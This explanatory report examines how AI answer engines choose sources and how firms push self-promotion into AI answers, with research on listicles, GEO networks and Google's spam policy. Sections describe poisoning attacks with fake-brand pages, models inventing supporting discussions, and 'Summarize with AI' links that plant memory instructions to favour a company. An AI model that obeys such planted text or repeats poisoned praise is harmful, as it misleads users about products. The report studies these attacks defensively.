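# How AI answer engines should treat interested sources and commercial self-promotion

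## How an AI answer comes to name one firm and not another

AI answer engines reply to a question in their own words, usually after reading web pages. The best-known examples are ChatGPT search, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Perplexity. They return a few paragraphs, often with a handful of sources, rather than a conventional search engine's ranked list of links for the user to read. When someone asks what to buy, the answer names products and the firms behind them.

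Firms themselves publish many of the pages that answer engines use to write such answers. Some firms also pay specialists for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that answer engines cite it or recommend its subject. Operators, the companies that run the engines, therefore have to choose how to treat a page whose publisher gains if readers believe it. Some operators also have commercial interests, because they sell advertising or run shopping and travel services.

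Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, about four in ten used them to search for information, and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Figures for shopping are less reliable. Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier; 17% planned to compare prices or deals with it. Yet the National Retail Federation found that 49% of the consumers it surveyed planned to use AI for holiday purchases, according to Bennett (2026), in *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*. YouGov's figure for Black Friday and Cyber Monday was 34% of holiday shoppers, according to KPRC AM 950's *More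 Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026). These shopping surveys measure intentions, and they cover the holidays, when many people want to choose a present themselves, so they may not reflect how people shop for something like an office chair, which is seldom a present.

### From a question to a few pages

The office chair example comes from *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Alice asks ChatGPT, "What is the best office chair?" and wants neutral advice. ErgoChair, an invented retailer, wants the sale and has hired a GEO provider to get its products into the reply. OpenAI, which operates ChatGPT, wants the reply to be helpful.

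According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question like Alice's into one or more targeted queries for its search partners, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. It can also draw on the user's approximate location and saved memories, so if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for good vegan restaurants in that city. Two people who type the same question about chairs can therefore set off different searches. Google calls its own version of this step "query fan-out".

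Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent hundreds of commercial questions to the engines through their programming interfaces (APIs) and recorded the rewritten queries. ChatGPT's model split each question into about four keyword-style queries and kept 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries, and 28% included a brand that the user had not mentioned. So the model can add a firm's name to a search before the engine fetches any pages.

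The searches bring back candidate pages, and the engine keeps only some of them. Call the question *q* and the set of candidate pages *D*. The engine gives each page *d* a relevance score *s*(*q*, *d*), and the *k* pages with the highest scores form the retained context, *C*(*q*):

*C*(*q*) = the *k* pages in *D* with the highest *s*(*q*, *d*)

The language model, *G*, then writes the answer *a* from the question and those pages:

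*a* = *G*(*q*, *C*(*q*))

This is a slightly simplified version of the notation in Wen and colleagues. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same equation for the writing step. A GEO provider therefore has two separate jobs. It must add text to *D* that scores well against the many ways people might phrase the question, which Wen and colleagues call a retrieval booster. It also needs a ranking shifter, which is text that moves the product up the model's ranking once the page is in *C*(*q*).

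### The cutoff

The limit *k* is a hard edge. Suppose an engine keeps four pages, and has six candidates with these invented scores:

| Candidate page | Sellers discussed on it | Score on Monday | Score on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine test | A, B | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Firm B's own "best office chairs" list | B, A | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Forum thread | A, C | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| Independent review | ErgoChair | 0.742 | 0.742 |
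| Firm C's buying guide | C | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Shop catalogue | A | 0.700 | 0.700 |

On Monday the review of ErgoChair ranks fourth, the last of the four pages retained. Overnight Firm C rewrites the title of its guide to match the question more closely, and the guide's score rises by 0.007, less than one percent. On Tuesday the guide takes fourth place and the review drops out. No other retained page mentions ErgoChair, so the answer won't name it unless the model supplies the name from its training, even though neither its chairs nor the review has changed. The magazine test could lose 0.08 from its score and still be among the four.

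Wen and colleagues argue more generally that exposure in the answer depends on a discrete set of pages, so a tiny change in a score can make exposure jump abruptly. They also ran a small test on 30 pairs of questions with seven OpenAI and Gemini models. With every Gemini model, rewording a question changed the cited websites in every pair. Some of that change would probably have happened without rewording, since answers vary from run to run.

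Real engines are more complicated than the table because they run several searches, pool the results, and do not publish *k*. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Pages in the lower half of the list had passed the cutoff but still had little chance of a citation. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

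### Retrieval against writing

Chen and Koudas's October 2026 study is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much happens before the model starts to write. They collected answers every day for 90 days, using 651 questions about home internet service in the United States, a market with a few large brands, and 55 about a niche of business software with many small vendors. This produced 158,099 answers and 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity.

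Popular websites collect citations for reasons unrelated to how any one page is written, so the two researchers compared pages only with others on the same site. The results contradicted much GEO advice. Across all websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations, but within a site the difference was −3.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Structured data, summary boxes and author boxes followed the same pattern. Pages whose title or best paragraph closely matched the questions still had 14% to 15% more citations for each standard deviation of improvement in the match.

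They then replayed the 651 questions 13 times through the APIs. For ChatGPT, the API shows the ranked list of pages that each search returned, and all 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited in the replay were on those lists. How often a page appeared on the lists, and how often it appeared in the top five, accounted for 32% of the differences in citation counts between pages of the same site (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). Fourteen measured properties of the pages accounted for 2.8%.

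Chen and Koudas conclude that most of the variation they observed arises in retrieval, though their replay explained only 32% of it. However, they ran the replay after the 90 days of collection, and the engine's results drift. The replay explained only 14% of the variation in citations from the first two weeks but 42% in those from the last days, so a replay run during collection would presumably have explained more than 32%. In the software market the gap was narrower, 30% against 10%, and with only 629 pages it was not statistically significant. The safe reading is that, for ChatGPT in a market of large brands, the engine's own search matters far more than anything the researchers could measure on the page.

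Outsiders also struggle to tell which pages an engine retrieved but did not cite. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) captured 180 answers from ChatGPT's consumer interface in July 2026. Of the 604 URLs credited in those answers, only five were among the 1,481 in the search results that the interface exposed. This probably does not contradict the 100% in the API replay, because the API returns the sources from every search call, while the consumer interface plausibly exposes the results of only one search. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells visibility measurement and who declare that interest, argue that an engine writes its displayed source list along with the answer, so the list cannot show which pages the engine retrieved and passed over. The replay avoids this problem for the API, but it used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and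 nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the consumer product works the same way.

### Citing a page and recommending a firm

A citation links to a page as a source, while a recommendation names a firm or product as a good choice. The two often appear together, but an answer can cite ErgoChair's website for the length of its warranty and then advise Alice to buy from Firm A. It can also recommend ErgoChair based on a magazine test without linking to ErgoChair's website.

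The engines also differ in whose pages they cite. In the home internet market, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, against 17% of Gemini's. At equal rank in its search results, ChatGPT's odds of citing a brand's own page were 1.71 times higher than for other pages. These figures don't measure how often the answers recommended those brands, and neither does the visibility score that Wu and colleagues use. That score adds up how much of an answer cites a page and how early the citations appear, so a page that supplies unflattering facts would score just as well.

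Recommendations also come from training. A language model learns associations between brands and qualities from its training text, and it can name a brand without drawing on any page. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that was not in the question, no cited page contained that brand's name. Chen and Koudas also asked the models, with search switched off, which brands they would recommend. ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time when the brand was on that list for the question and 11% of the time otherwise, so training affects retrieval too.

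To isolate the effect of brand names, the researchers gave the models five product profiles of equal length, keeping the facts the same and either masking or showing the names. Showing the names lowered the share of ChatGPT answers that placed the cable company Spectrum in the top three by 33 points and raised Google Fiber's share by 12. Even when ChatGPT was told in the prompt that the names were random and carried no information, it placed the same profile in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another.

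Small firms mostly lack this second route. Without search, the model behind ChatGPT named the tracked software vendors for only 2% to 16% of the questions. The odds that ChatGPT's answer would name one of these vendors were 39.7 times as high when it cited a third-party page naming that vendor, compared with 4.2 times as high for the home internet providers. An unknown chair maker depends almost wholly on search results and has the most reason to fill the web with praise of itself.

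### Three kinds of interest and four treatments

An interested source is any page whose publisher gains if readers believe what it says about a product or firm. Examples include a firm's page saying its chair is the best, a review site that earns commission on each sale, and a self-promotional listicle, which is a "best of" list with the publisher's own product at the top. Several studies have counted how often answer engines use these listicles.

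A paid placement is a position or mention that an advertiser bought from the operator of the answer engine. Every other result is organic. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT selects its product listings independently, they are not ads, and OpenAI's partnerships do not influence them, so they count as organic. Organic results can still rely on interested sources, because OpenAI takes some of the product data behind its lists of sellers directly from the merchants.

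The operator may also favour its own services by ranking or displaying them above similar ones from third parties, which is usually called self-preferencing. The operator knows which services it owns and who has paid it, but it has to detect when a firm is praising itself, on pages that may look like independent reviews.

The operator can treat interested sources in four ways, each acting at a different point in the pipeline. Exclusion removes the page from *D*. Demotion lowers its score. Readers can still scroll to a demoted page in a list of links, but a hard cutoff can remove it from view. Taking 0.05 off the score of Firm B's list on Tuesday moves it from second place to fifth, just below the cutoff, which for Alice has the same effect as exclusion. The magazine test would stay in the top four after the same reduction.

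Discounting keeps the page in *C*(*q*) but gives less weight to its publisher's claims about itself. The engine might take the seat height and price from ErgoChair's site and ignore the sentence calling it the best chair on the market. Labelling uses the page and tells the reader about the interest. Wen and colleagues want labels only where the signal is hard to mistake, such as sponsorship markup or an affiliate link, and they want operators to demote or exclude sources that hide a commercial influence. One objection they list is that labels will be applied to honest pages and reduce trust in them whether or not their claims are true.

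All four treatments apply to pages. If the model names Firm A because of its training and not because of any retained page, the operator has no page to exclude, demote, discount or label.

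## How firms get their own praise into AI answers

A firm can do little about what a model learned in training, so most GEO work targets pages that an engine may find when it searches. Some firms only edit their own product pages, while others pay an agency to praise them from hundreds of accounts that appear unconnected to the firm.

GEO providers such as Profound and AirOps repeatedly question the engines for a client, record how often the answers mention or cite the client, and use the results to plan what to write next. Wen and colleagues studied the providers' websites and technical blogs and found that the providers write for outside platforms such as Reddit as well as for the client's own site. In China, sellers openly offer GEO services on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months, according to China Media Project (2026),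 a research group that follows Chinese media. One provider there claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform.

Research offers little support for such guarantees. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of work from November 2023 to July 2026, concluded that once an engine has retrieved a page, changes to that page can change the answer. It found no technique that had a stable effect, across platforms and over time, on whether engines find a page or on clicks and sales.

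Providers offer their clients a simpler proof, which 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) described in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). The provider usually asks an assistant about a product category before the work, when the brand is missing, and again afterwards, when the brand appears. But answers vary from run to run, so a brand can appear or vanish even if nobody has done any work. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), an audit of the brands that models name, similarly says that its own counts of brand mentions support no claim about the return on GEO spending.

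### The firm's own pages

Honest and deceptive firms both use GEO to gain exposure in AI answers. Wen and colleagues distinguish them by the limits they accept. An honest firm makes true facts clearer, cites real evidence and helps engines find it, while a deceptive one invents statistics and endorsements or plants text meant to instruct the model.

*What Gets Cited* (2026), a study of how pages compete for citations, gives typical honest advice: state the price and main specifications, include comparisons, keep dates current, and replace hedges with claims supported by evidence. If ErgoChair puts its chair's price, seat height and warranty at the top of its page, Alice probably gets a better answer. But a firm that drops the hedges without having the evidence is exaggerating.

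Facts can also mislead when the publisher hides who is speaking. Suppose ErgoChair pays for an accurate review of its chair under the name of an invented physiotherapist. Every measurement may be right, but the review looks to Alice like a second opinion when it is still ErgoChair's. This false independence matters a good deal for answer engines. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Beijing Youth Daily that a model more easily turns a claim into something like a consensus when many apparent sources repeat it in a tidy format.

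Firms' own pages already appear often among the sources for AI answers. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, classified the 26,283 source URLs that ChatGPT returned for 750 prompts about software, physical products and agencies. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. For physical products, a recommended brand's own product page appeared among the sources for 87.2% of prompts. A recommended firm's landing page appeared for 37.2% of software prompts and 30.4% of agency prompts.

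The sources that AI answers cite vary by engine and market. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that AI search leans towards third-party pages over a brand's own. But in the home internet market, ChatGPT, unlike Gemini, mostly cited the providers' own websites. A firm focused on Gemini therefore has more reason to get its praise onto third-party sites than one focused on ChatGPT.

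### Lists that favour their publisher

A self-promotional listicle falls between a product page and a planted review, because the firm publishes it openly on its own site but presents it as a comparison.

Allsopp found that "best" lists in blog format made up 43.8% of the pages ChatGPT drew on. This figure is usually misquoted, as it covers all such lists, including those by magazines and independent reviewers. Self-promotional lists make up a smaller share, which varies by market. In software, a recommended firm's own list was among the sources for 34% of prompts, compared with 17.2% for agencies and 4% for physical products. Product companies seldom write such lists because they don't want to recommend competitors. Software firms often do, and 169 of 250 Google searches for the best software of some kind returned at least one list whose publisher ranked itself first.

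Wells (2026), in *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, tracked listicles over time for Peec AI, which sells analytics for AI search. Peec ran a fixed set of software review prompts on six engines for twelve weeks, from December 2025 to February 2026, and each week took the thousand listicles that the engines retrieved most. This gave 13,000 listicles and 232,000 citations. Peec flagged a list as self-promotional if the publisher recommended its own product anywhere in it, even in seventh place.

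About 11% of the citations went to self-promotional lists. Their average share was 3.6% in ChatGPT, 10.3% in Google's AI Mode and 10.4% in Perplexity. The weekly rates moved by a few points without a clear trend, and Wells saw no sign that the engines had begun filtering such lists out. But the data cover only twelve weeks and end before most of the year's changes in how operators treat these lists, including changes to Google's spam policy.

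Allsopp's 34% and Peec's 3.6% both describe ChatGPT and software, but they are shares of different things. Allsopp's figure is the share of answers with a self-promotional list among their sources. Allsopp found about 35 sources per prompt, so if each of those answers has one such list, the lists make up about 1% of all sources. Peec's figure is a share of citations to listicles only. If listicles are about 44% of ChatGPT's sources, that is about 1.6% of the total. So self-promotional lists appear fairly often in software recommendations, but they are a small part of ChatGPT's sources.

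ChatGPT's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI filters self-praise. Wells mentions that pages from Zapier, a software company, made up about 1% of the URLs in ChatGPT and about 8% on other platforms. That seven-point difference is as large as the gap in self-promotion between ChatGPT and Perplexity, so Zapier alone could account for nearly all of the gap if most of its pages met Peec's definition.

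### Why the correlation settles little

Allsopp also manually reviewed 750 cited lists and found that the brands ChatGPT mentioned tended to rank near the top. The pattern was weaker in lists of ten or more entries. He concluded that agencies and software firms should publish lists that promote themselves, but the data cannot support that advice.

In a hypothetical market of 100 software firms, 40 are well known and 60 are obscure. Publishing a list has no effect on ChatGPT's recommendations, which include 60% of the well-known firms and 10% of the obscure ones. Because the well-known firms have bigger marketing departments, 30 of them publish a list, compared with 10 of the obscure firms.

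| | Publish a list | Recommended | Do not publish | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known firms | 30 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Obscure firms | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| All firms | 40 | 19 (48%) | 60 | 11 (18%) |

The publishers do more than twice as well, even though their lists did not help them. A marketer who saw only the bottom row would conclude that lists work and commission one.

ChatGPT can also cite a firm's list because it already tends to recommend the firm. When it adds to its searches a brand that its training leads it to recommend, the results will tend to include the firm's website and its flattering list. Allsopp's sample contained only lists that ChatGPT had already used, so it left out firms' failed attempts. Measuring the lists' effect would require choosing at random which of many similar firms publish one, then comparing how often the engines recommend each group.

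Ahrefs and Peec are also interested sources, because both sell tools that measure visibility in AI answers and gain if marketers believe that such visibility is valuable and that they can improve it. Ahrefs also publishes comparison lists that include its own products, as Allsopp says. Peec advises firms against self-promotional lists because the lists could harm their reputation and lead to penalties. The companies' counts are the useful part of their work, and a commercial interest does not make those counts wrong.

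### A list with no competition

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, ran an informal experiment. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their hot dog eating, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, he told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American interview. An invented ranking of hula-hooping traffic police also worked.

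Hardly any other page covered the subject, so Germain's article had almost no competition for a place above the cutoff. By contrast, a list of the best office chairs would have to outrank pages from magazines, shops and forums. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the title with her own article, the assistant still named Germain. Germain thought this was mainly because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

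Southern (2026) reported a similar split in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Researchers posted about a concept they had made up, and four AI search tools cited it within a week, but most of their posts on other topics did not get into the answers. Germain's trick has also stopped working. According to Gizmodo, Google later answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT stopped giving him the title. The two companies may only have fixed a case that had embarrassed them.

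AI answers are vulnerable to self-promotion on subjects that few people write about, including some serious ones. Germain said he found engines repeating a company's fake study of its own medical product and relying on sponsored material for financial advice.

### Planted posts on other sites

A firm that posts on a forum can benefit from the site's already high search ranking. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that user-generated content, text that any account holder can post, was the top search result for 52.4% of 225 Chinese product queries.

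Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured how one such post could affect deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with sources. They gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, from antivirus software to brunch. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved. To simulate an attack without posting anything on the real web, the researchers intercepted the search results and added praise of an invented product or business to one user-generated page per topic.

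The invented name can reach a report only if the system retrieves the altered page and then uses it:

P(named) = P(retrieved) × P(named, given retrieved)

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the invented entity in 50.6% of those, or about 31% of all its reports. The other two systems named it in 37% and 22% of reports. The higher figures in the paper's abstract, 38% to 51%, cover only runs in which the system had retrieved the altered page. Those rates varied widely by topic. An invented roadside assistance service got into 45% to 100% of the reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency investment into 0% to 30%. In a separate run of 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, one system recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

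The three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was old by 2026, and newer models may be harder to fool. Testing commercial products would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web, so the researchers counted the products' citations instead. Only 3 of the 748 citations (0.4%) in OpenAI's Deep Research led to user-generated pages, against 12.1% for Google's equivalent, so the attack is probably much less likely to affect OpenAI's answers. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit said they were already dealing with posts of this kind, and they changed their rules.

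Luo and Chen's simulation covered 12 more recent models. They took ten real search results for each product and replaced the main brand in some of them with a fake one, leaving the rest of the page unchanged. With one altered page at the top of the results, the most vulnerable models recommended the fake brand in 27% of cases. The same page further down had almost no effect. When the researchers altered the top three pages, the rate ranged from 13.3% for the most resistant model to 73.8% for the least. Larger and more expensive models were no more resistant, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the fake brands about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

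These rates apply only after a deceiver has won the top places in the search results, which is the difficult part. The altered pages also kept all the genuine praise originally written about a real product. The differences between categories are more informative. Averaged over the models, the fake brand succeeded in 22.8% of cases for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Models resist the fake when their training data covered the real brands, but a model with no training data on a district's restaurants has nothing to check the page against. Many of the answers that accepted the fake brand also included invented support, such as references to a "community discussion" that appeared on none of the pages.

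### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer rights broadcast featured a fictional fitness wristband called Apollo-9, advertised as having quantum-entanglement sensors and black-hole-level battery life. An industry insider had invented it for the programme and used commercial generative engine optimization (GEO) software to produce and spread more than a dozen promotional articles. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband within hours. Three days later, several assistants were recommending it, China Media Project reported.

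ByteDance replied that the practice had not affected its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said that such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may be true, but it does not address the problem, because the false material was in the pages that the models read.

China Media Project places the demonstration in a wider official campaign against "AI poisoning", which uses the same vocabulary for fake reviews and Western ideological influence. State television staged the test with a single product, so it shows that the trick can work but not how often. It also did little harm to the trade. By June, Beijing Youth Daily found providers selling "source management" and better "cognitive accuracy" for brands instead of influence over answers. 中国青年报 (China Youth Daily), in *AI给你的推荐可能是商家买来的* (2026), sent reporters undercover in November and found providers still promising priority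 mentions for a fee. The industry now has voluntary standards for measurement, contracts, pricing and manipulation. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, recommends them to Western marketers as a source of ideas.

### A network of accounts

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the trade that the broadcast illustrated. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO provider, noted which accounts published them, and used those accounts to find others that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They collected the output of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classified 466,357 articles as paid promotion.

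Only the two ordered articles are certainly paid. The rest is inferred, though carefully. A person checked a sample of accounts by hand and found that 92.3% of those the method had assigned to the network belonged there.

The accounts pose as news outlets or experts and have almost no readers. On Bilibili, the platform with the fullest records, the median account has 9 followers. The articles don't need readers as long as search engines find them. Most promote ordinary things such as skincare, supplements and exam courses. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of listicles on the main Bilibili accounts rose from 16% to 57%. GEO providers also advertise themselves through these accounts.

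Since June 2024, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles naming one client, a bicycle maker. Many of the articles rank road bike makers as "one king and four queens," with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

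To measure the network's reach, Tang and colleagues put ten buyer questions to nine assistants, usually three times each, and traced the cited pages. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages. Adding copies on other sites brought the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that named the client brought it to 20%. The 20% includes genuine coverage, so it is an upper bound on the network's share. They then asked eight assistants about the categories of 14 other clients and counted how often the answers named each client and how often they named a leading brand in its category. The table shows six of the eight assistants.

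| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | With copies elsewhere | With any page naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
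| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Overall, the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the category leader in 68%. That is a high rate for brands that few people outside their market would recognize, but nobody knows how much of it is due to the articles, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these firms without them. Some results suggest that the articles did not have a simple effect. Wenxin cited the network far more than any other assistant did, yet it named the clients less often than Gemini did, and clients with more articles did no better than clients with fewer.

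Other results are consistent with an effect. In the first round, 59% of answers named the client when a cited page did, compared with 15% when no cited page did. When the researchers asked which GEO providers were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertises through the network. Answers still included negative information, though. When the researchers asked whether a certain stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalized it.

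The network also adapted after the March broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. Titles announcing a ranking fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. An operator that filtered out ranked lists would have caught much of this network in 2025 but considerably less of it a year later. Tang and colleagues conclude that platforms and operators should look for coordination between accounts, because a provider can change the format of an article within days.

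### Instructions hidden from the user

Some firms give instructions directly to AI assistants instead of competing for search results. Microsoft (2026) calls one such practice AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first, in future conversations. If the assistant complies, it saves this to its memories about that user.

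Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links that passed through email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests included whole paragraphs of advertising copy to be stored.

Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot. It also sells the software it recommends for finding such links. Its count therefore shows that ordinary companies are trying this, but not how many assistants were affected.

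Unlike a planted article, which can affect anyone's answers, a planted memory affects only one person's, and it can last for months. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories when it searches, so a stored preference could influence which pages it looks for, before it has judged any of them. An operator won't catch the planted memory by screening web pages for self-praise, because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. The user can still delete the entry under saved memories in the assistant's settings.

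## Demoting and excluding self-promotional content

An operator can keep self-promotion out of its answers by excluding pages or demoting them below the cutoff. Google has done both in ordinary search results for years under its spam policies. In May 2026 it put in writing that those policies also cover AI answers.

### How a spam rule works

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. The practices it lists include hidden text, such as white words on a white background, which a search engine can read but a visitor can't see. They also include scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with or without AI. Link spam, a third practice, includes paying for articles whose links raise the buyer's ranking, though a site may sell links if it marks them as sponsored in the page's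 code.

Google's automated systems look for these practices. In some cases a person at Google also reviews the site and may impose a manual action. Either way, the site can rank lower or disappear from the results. Google notifies the owner of a manual action through Search Console, its tool for website owners, and the owner can ask for reconsideration.

Many of the definitions depend on the publisher's purpose. Fifty pages about office chairs are spam if ErgoChair wrote them mainly to climb the rankings, but legitimate if it wrote them to help buyers. The pages might look much the same either way, so Google has to infer the purpose from signs such as copied text.

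### What Google changed in May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Google expanded its general definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land (2026) explained that the change confirmed that existing rules apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the policy had never named, but created no new rule. A month earlier a Google spokesperson told The Verge that the company knew about low-quality listicles and was working to combat them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026).

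Google did not say what counts as manipulating an AI response. The practices it names don't include self-promotional lists, and Firm B's "best office chairs" list from Alice's search doesn't fit any of them. Firm B wrote the list itself, so it isn't third-party content. It is a single page, so it isn't scaled, and it has no hidden text or bought links. The general definition could cover it only if Google considers putting your own chair first to be manipulation rather than ordinary marketing.

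It is just as unclear whether the spam policy covers paid mentions. Google warns that seeking "inauthentic mentions" around the web is less helpful than it might seem. PPC Land treats this warning as part of the policy, but it sounds more like advice, and the list of named practices doesn't include it either. On the day of the change, Lily Ray, who leads work on search and AI visibility at the marketing agency Amsive, asked whether the warning covered paid mentions and deals in which two brands mention each other. It is also unclear how Google would tell a manufactured mention from a genuine one.

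Even a clear rule can take years to enforce. Google first used manual penalties against paid links, added an automated update called Penguin in 2012, and began using its SpamBrain system against link spam only in December 2022. PPC Land expects a similar delay for brand mentions, where the signs of manipulation are less familiar.

Google's policies apply only to Google Search. In February 2026 Microsoft's Bing, like Google, warned that keeping a separate version of a page for AI crawlers counts as cloaking, which means showing search engines something different from what visitors see. Outsiders can at least check whether ChatGPT and Perplexity keep listing self-promotional pages among their sources.

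### The case for keeping it out

The best argument for excluding self-promotional pages, rather than discounting or labelling them, is that an answer has room for only a few sources, and an advertisement takes up a place even if the model gives it little weight. In the invented example, Alice wants advice from somebody who doesn't sell chairs, but Firms B and C wrote two of the four pages the engine keeps on Tuesday. Excluding both would bring the independent review of ErgoChair back into the top four, which discounting or labelling them would not do.

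Citing self-promotional lists also affects firms. If Firm B's list gets it into the answers, Firm C has a reason to write one too. Once every seller has a list, none of them has an advantage, all of them have paid for a list, and Alice's answer draws on advertisements. A firm that spent the money on better chairs instead has fallen behind. Google made a version of this argument in November 2025 in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, writing that if sites could buy or trick their way up the rankings, they would displace sites that compete with their own content.

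It is hard to decide which interested sources to exclude. With Firms B and C gone, the shop catalogue moves into fourth place, but the shop also gains from selling chairs. The magazine may earn commission on the chairs it recommends. In the home internet market, ChatGPT mostly cited the providers' own websites, so an engine that excluded every interested source there would lose most of what it cites, including the pages that give prices and contract terms. Exclusion makes sense only for a narrower class of pages, such as those that conceal who wrote them.

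### Have the engines done it?

*The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports the figure that most suggests a crackdown. Seer analysed about two million ChatGPT citations from a fixed set of prompts between November 2025 and February 2026. Citations of listicles fell by 30% from December to January, from about 160,000 to 111,000.

But ChatGPT was citing fewer pages of every kind. Its total fell 22.7% from December to January, from 931,000 to 719,000. If listicles had kept their December share, January would have had about 124,000 of them, so roughly three quarters of the drop in listicles came from shorter source lists. Their share fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, then rose to 16.7% in the part of February that the data covered.

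The count is also a poor measure of self-promotion, because Seer treated any URL containing "best" or "top" as a listicle. That includes a magazine's test of the best chairs and, if Seer matched the letters literally, a page about laptops. Seer's examples of decline include a list from the software review site G2, which lost 73% of its ChatGPT citations, while its examples of growth include a page on which a software company, Inventive, ranks itself first. A filter against self-promotion would have had the opposite effect. On the same prompts, the share of listicles in Google's AI Overviews stayed flat or rose.

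Several software brands also lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in ordinary Google results in January 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional ‘best of’ listicles*, which summarized research by Ray. Many of these brands relied heavily on lists that put their own product first, often with the current year added to make the lists look fresh.

Ray called these early signs in her original analysis, *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* She looked for patterns among sites that a ranking change had hurt. That is a sensible way to find a possible cause, but it doesn't show how many sites published the same kind of list and lost nothing. The agency Grow and Convert replied that evidence from dozens of its clients strongly suggests she is wrong. The agency has its own interest in the question, since some of those clients had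 begun to ask whether their lists were worth having.

Wells saw no sign of filtering in AI answers over roughly the same winter and thought that any losses were case by case. This is compatible with Ray's account, because Google could have demoted a few heavy users of such lists in its search results without changing the lists' average share in AI answers.

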